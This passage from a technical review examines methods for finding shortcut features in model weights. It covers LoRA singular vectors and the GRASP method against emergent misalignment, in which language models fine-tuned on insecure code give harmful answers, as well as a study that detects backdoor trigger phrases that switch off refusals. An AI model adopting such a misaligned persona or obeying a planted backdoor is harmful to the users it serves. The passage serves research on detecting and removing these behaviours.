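Păduraru and colleagues reply that the external tools only generate and filter candidates, and that admitting class-related concepts did not cause problems at scale. Replacing the filtering model, Llama 3.1, with GPT-3.5 changed worst-group accuracy in the Waterbirds prompt test only from 50.3% to 49.5%. They also argue that adding BEE's concepts to images consistently made models less robust, which they say confirms that the concepts are spurious. That argument works for firefighters but not for ospreys, which look like bald eagles. Adding an osprey to a picture of some other bird might well produce more "bald eagle" predictions because of that resemblance alone.

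The team treats the linear probe as a diagnostic tool, though it may seem too simple to represent a full network. The transfer results give some support for this use, since networks trained in quite different ways also made mistakes on the firefighter images. The probe's simplicity makes its weights readable, whereas changes inside a network, such as the low-rank updates used to fine-tune language models, have no matching set of word embeddings. The team accepts that BEE can miss shortcuts that the captions leave out or that lie in fine pixel detail, which CLIP's embeddings may not preserve.

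The BEE team maintains that it uses the method to investigate correlations the classifier learned during training, and that the method's central signal, the alignment between weights and concepts, does not depend on the biases of the auxiliary models. This is true of the captioning and filtering tools, but CLIP supplies the starting weights, the image embeddings and the concept embeddings. The team has a good reason to look at the classifier instead of the data alone, because a CLIP model it fine-tuned on a difficult version of the Spawrious benchmark still reached 96% accuracy on the test set.

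The source of a shortcut matters little when deciding whether to deploy a classifier, because an inherited shortcut can cause the same mistakes as one learned from the training data. It matters more when repairing a dataset. The blog suggests that developers use BEE's lists to find out why the concepts correlate with the labels, but an inherited concept could lead them to look for a correlation that isn't in the data. On Waterbirds, experimenters could check this by training a second probe on the same birds pasted evenly onto both backgrounds. If a concept kept its score, the background correlation in the original training set could not be the cause.

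## Do fine-tuning updates in language models expose shortcuts?

Researchers study the structure of the weight changes inside a language model because they cannot match those changes to words, as BEE does with class weights. Many of them use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. This update is the matrix's drift from its pretrained weights. For a matrix of 5,120 × 5,120 weights and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 330,000 numbers instead of 26 million.

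Singular value decomposition splits the update into simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

When a vector $x$ enters the layer, the update adds $\sigma_i (v_i^\top x)\, u_i$ to the output for each $i$. The right singular vector $v_i$ therefore detects a pattern in the input, and the layer responds by adding a multiple of the left singular vector $u_i$ to its output, as *Superpose Task-specific Features for Model Merging* (2025) explains. *Model Merging* (2026) calls these vectors "task singular vectors", on the view that they encode the task. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading pair, $u_1$ and $v_1$, can instead reveal an unlabelled shortcut.

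### Emergent misalignment as shortcut learning

The main case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

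Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trace the problem to how the dataset was made. Its makers asked another language model to write code as if it were hiding malicious intent, so every example combines a task (writing vulnerable code) with a persona (a malicious author). A model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ can be written as an average over the personas $p$ it might adopt:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x).$$

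If fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more likely on every prompt, it also affects answers about history or health. On this account, the persona is the shortcut feature, and the training set contains no counterexamples.

There is some evidence that the misalignment persona helps a model fit the data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Before fine-tuning, moving the activations towards misalignment lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. The slope on secure code was −0.37, so much of the benefit is not specific to insecure code.

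*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers the rival explanation that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment. Drake and Eberstadt found about the same erosion in instruction-tuned models whether they were trained on secure or insecure code. Only LoRA training on insecure code moved a model towards the misaligned persona. This favours the persona account, at least for the Qwen2.5 models they studied.

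### The identification bound

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat $\Delta W$ as the sum of the gradients from all $N$ training examples, and split each gradient into a shortcut part and a task part. They then make three assumptions:

- **The shortcut is coherent.** Its part of every gradient is the same rank-one matrix, $\alpha_i u_S v_S^\top$, and only the positive strength $\alpha_i$ varies. Its average is $\bar\alpha$.
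- **The task is complex.** Its average gradient $\mu$ spreads about evenly over $r$ directions, since insecure code ranges from database attacks to hard-coded passwords. The rest of the task gradient is noise.
- **The shortcut is surprising.** $\bar\alpha$ is much larger than $\lVert\mu\rVert_F$, the overall size of the average task gradient, and much larger than the averaged noise. The reasoning is that a pretrained model can already write code but does not expect every answer to come from a malicious author.

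Under these assumptions,

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\cdot|v_1^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu\rVert_F}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r}} - \text{noise},$$

where the noise term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The left-hand side measures alignment. It is 1 if the leading singular vectors match the shortcut exactly and 0 if either is at right angles to it.

This is because a task gradient spread evenly over $r$ directions has a strength of only $\lVert\mu\rVert_F/\sqrt{r}$ in each. The update is strongest along the leading pair, so that pair will lie close to the shortcut if $\bar\alpha$ is well above that strength. The factor of 2 is needed because the task can both weaken the update along the shortcut and strengthen it along a competing direction. The table ignores noise.

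| Task-to-shortcut ratio, $\lVert\mu\rVert_F/\bar\alpha$ | Task rank $r$ | Each task direction, relative to the shortcut | Alignment is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Alignment cannot be below 0, so a bound of −1 is uninformative. In that row the shortcut is exactly as strong as each task direction, and the leading pair could be the shortcut, a task direction, or a mixture. The last row shows that a task with a larger total gradient is not a problem if that gradient is spread over enough directions, so an appendix to the paper uses a weaker version of the third assumption.

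### When the task dominates

Nobody can calculate the bound for a real model, because that would require separating the shortcut from the task in advance. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say it is a feature that the bound becomes uninformative when the shortcut does not dominate, since the method then identifies nothing. But singular value decomposition returns a leading pair of singular vectors for any update. If the task dominates, that pair belongs to the task, and the user cannot tell this from the calculation.

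*AdaRank* (2025), a paper on merging models, notes that the top singular components of a single task's update are effective at reducing that task's loss. According to *Not All Task Vectors Need Equal Rank* (2026), tasks also differ in how broadly their updates spread over singular directions. A task with many subtopics therefore does not necessarily have a high rank.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest checking for a gap between the first and second singular values. On average, $\sigma_1$ was 2.3 times $\sigma_2$ in their medical experiment and 2.8 times in their political one. A gap shows that one direction dominates, but a simple task could also produce a gap. They don't report this ratio for insecure code or for a harmless comparison such as training on good medical advice.

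Nadaf's measurements cast some doubt on the third assumption. He compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code framed as educational. The insecure version pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder, by about 7% of the push the two shared. A first step on ordinary chat pushed harder in that direction than insecure code did. The test measures the effect on selected answers, not the size of the whole gradient, but it gives no sign of a persona that dominates from the start.

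### GRASP

The method for removing the shortcut is called GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns):

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA as usual.
2. Compute the leading singular pair of the update at every adapted matrix.
3. Discard the update and fine-tune again from the pretrained weights, removing that pair's component from each gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u_1^\top g\, v_1)\,u_1 v_1^\top.$$

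If $u_1$ and $v_1$ are both $(1, 0)$, for example, this changes only the top-left entry:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pretrained weights keep their existing component along this direction, which the model may need for legitimate purposes. The new update can still produce output along $u_1$ in response to other inputs, so those inputs could bring the persona back. Under the three assumptions, the projection removes at most about $1/\sqrt{r}$ of the average task gradient, or a quarter at task rank 16.

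The optimiser rescales gradients after the projection, which could let the blocked component back in. Very little of it returned in the medical experiment, where the ratio of this component to the size of the whole update averaged 0.015 after GRASP, compared with 0.718 after ordinary training.

### Insecure code

For the first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions and counted the misaligned ones, both with and without filtering out incoherent answers. They measured task performance as the share of 1,000 held-out coding prompts on which the model wrote vulnerable code. This share was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

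One baseline for GRASP was a labelled probe, which blocks gradients in the same way but finds its direction by comparing activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The other baselines were two versions of CAFT (concept ablation fine-tuning), which removes labelled directions from the activations during training.

| Method | Misaligned, filtered | Misaligned, unfiltered | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
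| Ordinary LoRA | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT-PCA | 0.5% | not given | 84.8% |
| CAFT-SAE | 2.4% | not given | 87.3% |
| Labelled probe, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled probe, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labelled probe, misalignment returned in the second epoch. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model encoding the persona along new directions. With GRASP, misalignment stayed at zero, but the model needed a third epoch to come close to the task performance that ordinary training reached in about two.

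The gap between 4.0% and 59.1% suggests that GRASP removed more than a malicious persona. Most of the answers counted in the unfiltered figure were probably incoherent as prose, and many may have been code. Drake and Eberstadt found that models trained on this dataset often answer ordinary questions with code. GRASP eliminated these answers as well, so the blocked directions may have encoded a tendency to write code whatever the question.

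### Medical advice and politics

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller chat model, and 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. The "task" was to give such advice only on medical questions. A judge model scored how closely answers followed the instructions used to create the dataset, on a scale from 0 to 5. The two ablation baselines used a direction from the same LoRA update but removed it from the activations instead of the gradients.

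| Method | Misaligned, filtered | Misaligned, unfiltered | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.28 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 1.1% | 2.85 |
| Ablation when answering | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 |

GRASP had less misalignment than ablation during training but also lower adherence. The counts are small (2.7% of 800 answers is about 22, and 0.5% is four), and the results have no error bars.

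The third experiment trained the same small model on 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. A judge model then rated the trained model's political lean on topics such as healthcare and gun control, and rated the financial substance of its advice from 0 to 5.

| Method | Right-leaning score | Change | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | – | 1.69 |
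| Ordinary LoRA | 0.473 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 0.459 | +0.123 | 0.87 |
| Ablation when answering | 0.416 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP more than halved the drift. The paper calls the score the probability of a right-leaning response, but the judge's ratings convert to 1 for right, 0 for left and 0.5 for neutral or mixed. If the score is their average, a perfectly neutral model would score 0.5, and the rise to 0.473 could partly reflect left-leaning answers becoming neutral. Fine-tuning also made the financial advice worse, so GRASP had no task improvement to preserve and only limited the damage.

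### Does blocking identify the shortcut?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that blocking the leading direction would have destroyed task performance if that direction had encoded the task. Their own assumptions undermine this argument. If the task is spread over many directions, a model that loses one can compensate with the others when it retrains, so it could perform well even if the blocked direction encoded part of the task.

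The fall in misalignment is better evidence, but there was no control in which GRASP blocked a different direction. Drake and Eberstadt ran such a control when they removed their persona direction from the activations during LoRA training on insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6% when they removed the persona direction, and to 4.4% when they removed a random one. A random direction would be too weak a control for GRASP, because an ordinary update has almost no component along it. Blocking the second singular pair, or the leading pair from training on secure code, would be a fairer test. Measuring how closely the leading singular vector matches the labelled probe would also help, since the published comparison covers only the effects of blocking each.

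The medical results suggest that the direction was not purely a shortcut. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues removed it from the finished model's activations, broad misalignment nearly vanished, but the model engaged with only a third of the medical questions. Nadaf saw a similar trade-off in a 14-billion-parameter model. Removing a persona subspace (a small set of directions) from its activations throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, but the model also stopped learning the narrow task. He cautions that the two measures are not independent because both come from the same alignment score.

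Nadaf had much less success with weights. Blocking the same subspace in the weight gradients left misalignment at 26.6%, against 26.7% without blocking. He also built a subspace from the weight updates of already misaligned models and prevented a new update from using it. Misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. These results suggest that GRASP's complete success on insecure code may not carry over to other models, although GRASP blocks directions from the model's own first update, which neither test did.

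Interfering with a persona direction during fine-tuning can even increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the persona. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, while steering along random directions left it at or below its original level. They think the optimiser overcompensated for the steering. GRASP removes a component without pushing in the opposite direction, so it may avoid this problem.

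### Is the persona rank one?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the persona as a single direction, and justify this by citing two 2025 studies, one by Turner and colleagues and one by Soligo and colleagues. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites the same studies for the finding that even a single rank-one LoRA adapter can cause emergent misalignment. According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues also found that removing one linear direction from the activations neutralises misalignment across different fine-tunes.

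These findings support the assumption of a coherent shortcut, but they do not show that the shortcut is the leading direction of a larger update. A rank-one adapter has only one direction, so anything it learns about the task must share that direction with the persona.

Drake and Eberstadt come closer to testing this. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at different LoRA ranks and measured both broad misalignment and how often the model wrote insecure code.

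| LoRA rank | Broad misalignment | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

At rank 1, the model learned the persona but very little of the task. This fits the idea that the persona is the easiest single direction for an update to use. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, where misalignment stayed at about 2% or below at every rank.

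The training method also matters. Full fine-tuning on the same insecure code produced almost no misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter model and moved its activations slightly away from the persona. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused misalignment in about 22% of answers, but the shortcut was not rank one. Misalignment returned gradually as Drake and Eberstadt kept more of that update's leading singular directions and discarded the rest.

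Studies also disagree about whether different datasets lead to the same persona. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research in which different misaligned models converge on a shared linear representation. Nadaf found that three models trained on different kinds of bad advice had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found much weaker overlap, with similarities of 0.03 to 0.27 between personas from different datasets after they corrected for the uneven spread of activations.

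### Backdoors and ordinary skills

Singular vectors can also reveal deliberately planted behaviour. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and take the top 20 left singular vectors of the difference for two matrices in each layer. They record how strongly normal conversations align with each vector, then flag any input whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

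They tested this on models with backdoors, which are secret trigger phrases that switch off a model's refusals. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts with the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged 66.67%, probably because the trigger words were common in ordinary conversations. In one poisoned model they examined closely, the vector that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was the twelfth in its matrix, so blocking only the leading pair, as GRASP does, would have missed it.

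In ordinary chat models, many of the top vectors correspond to skills and styles from fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three such models and had a language model summarise the conversations that aligned most and least with each vector. The summaries included step-by-step mathematics, refusals, emoji and prompts for image generators. The method missed some training content. Political material made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the sampled fine-tuning data for OLMo, one of the three models, but none of OLMo's vectors received a political label.

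## Does a shortcut in the weights mean the model uses it?

Whether an encoded shortcut affects a network's predictions depends on the weights that later layers give it. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers for each photograph, $b$ for the bird and $g$ for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. It outputs

$$f = w_b\,b + w_g\,g$$

and predicts "waterbird" when $f$ is positive. Changing the background while keeping the bird moves $f$ by $2w_g$. With $w_b = 1$ and $w_g = 0$, the background has no effect. With $w_g = 0.4$ it changes the model's confidence but never its prediction, and with $w_g = 2$ it determines every prediction. A linear probe for the background would score 100% in all three cases, because it depends only on $b$ and $g$ and not on the weights that the model gives them.

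### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use this distinction to repair trained classifiers. Their method is called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network by ordinary ERM.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze everything else.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every group is equally large.

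To build the balanced set, they keep all of the smallest group in the validation data and draw the same number of examples from each of the other groups. They repeat the fit on ten random subsets and average the weights. The table includes MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may contradict the first. The shortcut in this dataset is negation words such as "never".

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Last layer refitted | Group DRO |
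|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The 18-point gain on Waterbirds from refitting the last layer shows that the bird was already decodable from the frozen features and that the old last layer used this information badly. The gain is weaker evidence about how much the old layer relied on the background, because the new layer was also trained on new images and balanced classes.

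In a more direct test, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds mixture scored 73.8% in its worst group on ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any counterexamples scored 38.4% and 94.0%. The birds were the same in both tests, so changing the background caused the difference in predictions.

They also revisited the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut and the core feature in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A refitted last layer could still classify the bottom half with high accuracy when it held another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it held a photograph of a car or truck, the most complex core feature. When 1% or 5% of the training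 images were counterexamples, a refitted last layer could decode the core feature in all three versions, almost as well as if the network had trained on the bottom half alone.

### Core features under ordinary training

Methods such as Group DRO could improve worst-group accuracy by learning better features or by weighting the same features better. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) separated these two effects by refitting the last layer after each kind of training. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% in the worst group and Group DRO 90.6%. After refitting, ERM scored 91.1% and Group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points once the last layer had been refitted. Most of Group DRO's advantage therefore came from how its last layer weighted the features.

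Pretraining accounts for much of the Waterbirds result. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy when only its last layer was trained on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning the whole network on Waterbirds before refitting the last layer raised this only to 92.9%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning. Training on the target data improved the core features more on CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays than on Waterbirds.

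A last layer fitted to predict the background, which is the shortcut, instead of the bird scored about 91% in its worst group, almost the same as the refitted bird classifier. Because the same frozen features can support either classifier, the decoding scores do not show whether the original last layer was using the bird or the background.

Weight decay also seems to have acted mainly on the last layer. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after refitting. Comparisons of worst-group accuracy across weight decay settings, like those in the section on weight norms, can therefore miss an improvement in the features.

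### When refitting works

Later work changed the explanation for these gains. Some studies had found that refitting helped even when the held-out data were as skewed as the training data, which suggested that the two-stage procedure itself removed shortcuts. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which training maps all the examples of a class to nearly the same point in feature space. Majority examples would dominate that point, and refitting on held-out data that had not collapsed would produce a fairer classifier. But they saw no collapse on any of four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training.

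They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the refitting. The total amount of data stayed fixed, and the ERM models in the comparison also received the held-out examples. Refitting gave a significant gain only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and did harm when it was worse balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the worst-group accuracy of a refitted model had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a model trained from the start at the same ratio.

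Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to hidden balancing. For example, one method used half of the Waterbirds validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set. A last layer refitted on skewed data therefore tends to give the shortcut a large weight again, so a failed refit does not show that the core feature is missing.

### Which layers are responsible?

Refitting one layer repairs a lot, which suggests the shortcut might be located there. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* by training different parts of a network on different data. They made a clean version of each dataset, in which the cue carried no information about the label, and a skewed version, in which the cue nearly always matched the label. The cues were a handwritten digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 images, the background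 in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. They used three convolutional networks and a transformer, each divided into six blocks, with the final linear layer as the sixth.

To measure what they call core feature forgetting, they train two networks side by side. One sees only skewed images. The other copies its first $k$ blocks from that network after every step and trains its remaining blocks on the clean versions of the same images. Let $E(k)$ be the second network's error on clean test images. Then $E(0)$ is the error of a fully clean network and $E(6)$ that of a fully skewed one, and block $k$ is responsible for the share

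$$\frac{E(k)-E(k-1)}{E(6)-E(0)}.$$

For spurious feature encoding, they do the reverse. They copy the first $k$ blocks from a clean network and train the rest on skewed images. A block's share is how much the error falls when that block is also made clean. For a ResNet-18 pretrained and then fine-tuned on Waterbirds, the skew raised the error from 2.1% to 18.2%. The blocks' shares were as follows.

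| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (last layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Forgetting | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |

The last column combines two experiments. Training the last layer on clean images, on top of skewed features, removed 67% of the extra error. Training it on skewed images, on top of clean features, caused only 0.4% of the extra error. Most of the extra error from the last layer therefore arose only when the features beneath it had also been trained on skewed data. In comparable runs across all the datasets and architectures, the last layer's share of forgetting was between 67% and 88%, which fits the success of refitting. For the last layer, this share is by definition equal to another measure, the amplification of the shortcut, so the word "forgetting" is slightly misleading here.

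Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that no single block contains the shortcut. On CIFAR-10 with a strong corner digit, they copied one block from the skewed network and trained the other five on clean images. No block reproduced more than 10% of the extra error. When they instead copied one block from the clean network and trained the others on skewed images, the most effective block removed 76% of it. The six shares added up to between 3% and 21% in the first test and between 108% and 151% in the second, so the blocks interact and their effects are not additive.

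The location also varied with the cue, as networks encoded the corner digit in earlier blocks than they encoded gender. Dataset and architecture explained most of the variation in location (87.0% in the introduction, 83.8% in the results). The shares helped predict which blocks would benefit from a different learning rate or from freezing, but not which would benefit from a different weight decay.

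The experiment provides causal evidence because it changes the training data for some blocks and measures the effect on test errors. But this evidence concerns how a shortcut forms during training. The experiment also requires a clean counterpart to the training set and many new networks, so a developer could not apply it to a finished model with an unknown history.

### Comparing classifiers inside one model

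Comparing weight vectors needs less computation. BEE compared a classifier's weights with word embeddings. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (Wong, Pegios and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the weights of classifiers that use the same features. It studies ultrasound images with metadata such as the scanner model. If the weights for predicting a diagnosis point in the same direction as those for predicting the scanner, the paper takes this as a sign that the diagnosis relies on the scanner.

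The procedure projects all the weight vectors onto the directions in which the features vary most, keeping at least 50 directions and 99% of the variance. The score is the cosine similarity between the projected vectors for a main-task class and a metadata class. Scores between unrelated tasks formed a narrow distribution around zero, which serves as the chance level.

The first test used a network that identifies which part of a fetus an image shows (head, abdomen, femur or thorax). A probe on its frozen features predicted the scanner correctly for 76.8% of images, but the weights for body parts and scanners were close to perpendicular. A second network, trained to predict the scanner as well, did so with 96.9% accuracy, and its weights for the two tasks were also close to perpendicular. This low alignment suggests that neither network used information about the scanner to identify the body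 part.

To validate the method, the team then planted a shortcut. In a balanced dataset, each combination of body part and scanner had 300 images. In a biased dataset, about 70% of the images of each body part came from a single scanner. Alignment stayed at chance with the balanced data and rose with the biased data, most strongly in networks trained on both tasks at once.

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* treats this rise as confirmation that the model had adopted the shortcut. However, accuracy on body parts was about the same with both datasets, and the experiment did not show that changing the scanner would change a prediction. The paper also concedes that alignment cannot show whether the model uses the scanner to predict the body part or the scanner classifier uses the body part to predict the scanner.

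### How correlated inputs align two classifiers

The second possibility needs no shortcut in the main task at all. Let the core feature $c$ equal the label and let $s$ be the shortcut, both ±1, with correlation $\rho$. Suppose the model represents the core feature exactly and the shortcut with some noise:

$$z = (c,\ s + \text{noise}), \quad \text{with noise variance } \sigma^2.$$

The best linear classifier for the label, in the least-squares sense, has weights $(1, 0)$. It ignores the second coordinate, so changing the shortcut never affects its output. The best linear classifier for the shortcut has weights proportional to

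$$(\rho\sigma^2,\ 1-\rho^2).$$

Its first weight is positive because $c$ is a useful clue to $s$ when the direct evidence for $s$ is noisy. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of examples, then $\rho = 0.8$, and with $\sigma^2 = 1$ the cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.91, even though the label classifier doesn't use the shortcut at all. If the shortcut and the label were uncorrelated in the probe's training data, $\rho$ and the cosine would both be 0. The scanner classifiers in the planted test were trained on the biased images, so this effect could have produced some or all of the rise in alignment.

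Low alignment can mislead too. Suppose that switching scanners shifts the features by $(1, 1)$, with a noise variance of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The best scanner classifier has weights proportional to $(0.1, 1)$, so it relies mainly on the less noisy coordinate. A diagnosis classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ has a cosine of only 0.10 with the scanner classifier, but its output still changes by 1 when the scanner changes. The paper's claim that low alignment rules out shortcut learning as the cause of a failure on a new scanner is therefore too strong.

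### Predicting preterm birth

Wong and colleagues applied the method to SA-SonoNet, a network that predicts preterm birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. The network's last step averages 252 numbers, so they represented its classifier by a vector of 252 ones. The table shows how closely each metadata classifier aligns with this vector, and how well the frozen features predict that metadata item, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing scores 50%.

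| Metadata | Alignment with preterm birth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical length | moderate | 80.0% |
| Pixel spacing | moderate | 95.3% |
| Scanner | weak | 77.2% |
| Birth weight | strong | 61.2% |

They find the alignment with cervical length reassuring because doctors use this measurement to judge the risk of preterm birth. They dismiss the strong alignment with birth weight as meaningless because the features barely encode birth weight. Correlation could explain that alignment, since premature babies weigh less and a probe with little direct information about weight can use whatever predicts prematurity. The same effect could contribute to the alignment with cervical length, so that alignment does not show that the network measures the cervix. The network receives pixel spacing, an acquisition setting, as an input, so its apparent independence of the scanner does not extend to acquisition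 in general.

### Alignment in language models

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) asks whether alignment can predict a loss of robustness. At each layer, one linear probe predicts the task label and another predicts the shortcut. Correlation-dependent representational entanglement (CDRE) is the absolute cosine between their weight vectors. Neither probe is the classifier that makes the model's predictions, so CDRE is less directly tied to those predictions than the ultrasound measure is.

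Singh fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three shortcuts. In a sentiment task, the shortcut was either capitalisation, with negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, or a prefix, with each sentence starting with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" according to its label. The third was word overlap between the two sentences of a MultiNLI pair. When 99% of the training examples had the capitalisation cue, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and CDRE in the deep layers was high.

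Singh then trained with a penalty on the alignment between the two probe directions and compared this with ordinary training and with JTT, which retrains on a first model's mistakes. The table gives accuracy on test data without the shortcut.

| Shortcut and model | Ordinary | CDRE penalty | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals, Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
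| Speaker, Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker, Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

The penalty did not help with the speaker cue. A probe could decode that cue almost perfectly, but CDRE was already below 0.01 at the end of ordinary training, so the penalty had little alignment to remove. Singh infers that an encoded shortcut does harm only when it aligns with the task.

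Another of the paper's results contradicts this. In a run with fewer training examples, Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower without the speaker cue than with it, twice the gap for word overlap. Yet CDRE in the deep layers was roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for both shortcuts. A model can evidently depend heavily on a cue whose probe direction is only weakly aligned with the task. In the sentiment task, the accuracy gap is better evidence of reliance because the cue changes the formatting but not the words of the sentence.

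The gains from the penalty need replication. All four are exactly 10.0 points, which is odd across two tasks and two models. JTT was a weak baseline in the capitalisation task, since Llama's first model made only seven mistakes on 10,000 training examples, so JTT had almost nothing to reweight. A penalty on randomly chosen directions, like the random-concept control used for BEE, would help show whether reducing the alignment caused the improvement.

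## Can weights alone tell a shortcut from a valid feature?

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, each labelled 1 or 0, in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. The same labels could have come from an ornithologist who looked at the birds, in which case the background is the shortcut, or from a geographer who looked at the scenery, in which case the bird is the shortcut.

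Training turns the data $D$, the starting weights $\theta_0$ and a random seed $r$ into final weights:

$$\theta_T = \mathcal{A}(D, \theta_0, r).$$

If these inputs and the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ are the same in both worlds, so are the final weights, the drift and every loss during training. A diagnostic that uses only this information must label the same feature a shortcut in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

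An experimenter can still change the backgrounds to find out which feature the network uses. But whether using the background is a mistake depends on what the labels were meant to record, and the weights contain no information about that.

### Counterexamples and label noise

Suppose we add 50 correctly labelled photographs in which the bird and the background disagree. The new labels follow the bird in the ornithologist's world and the background in the geographer's. The two datasets now differ, so the weights can differ too. But a diagnostic is hardly necessary, because anyone who knows the two candidate features can check which one always agrees with the label.

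Label noise can make the worlds indistinguishable again. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with coloured digits drawn equally from two data sources, called environments. In one world, shape defines the label, 25% of the recorded labels are wrong, and colour usually matches the recorded label, even when it is wrong. In the other, colour defines the label, 15% of the recorded labels are wrong, and shape usually matches the recorded label. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

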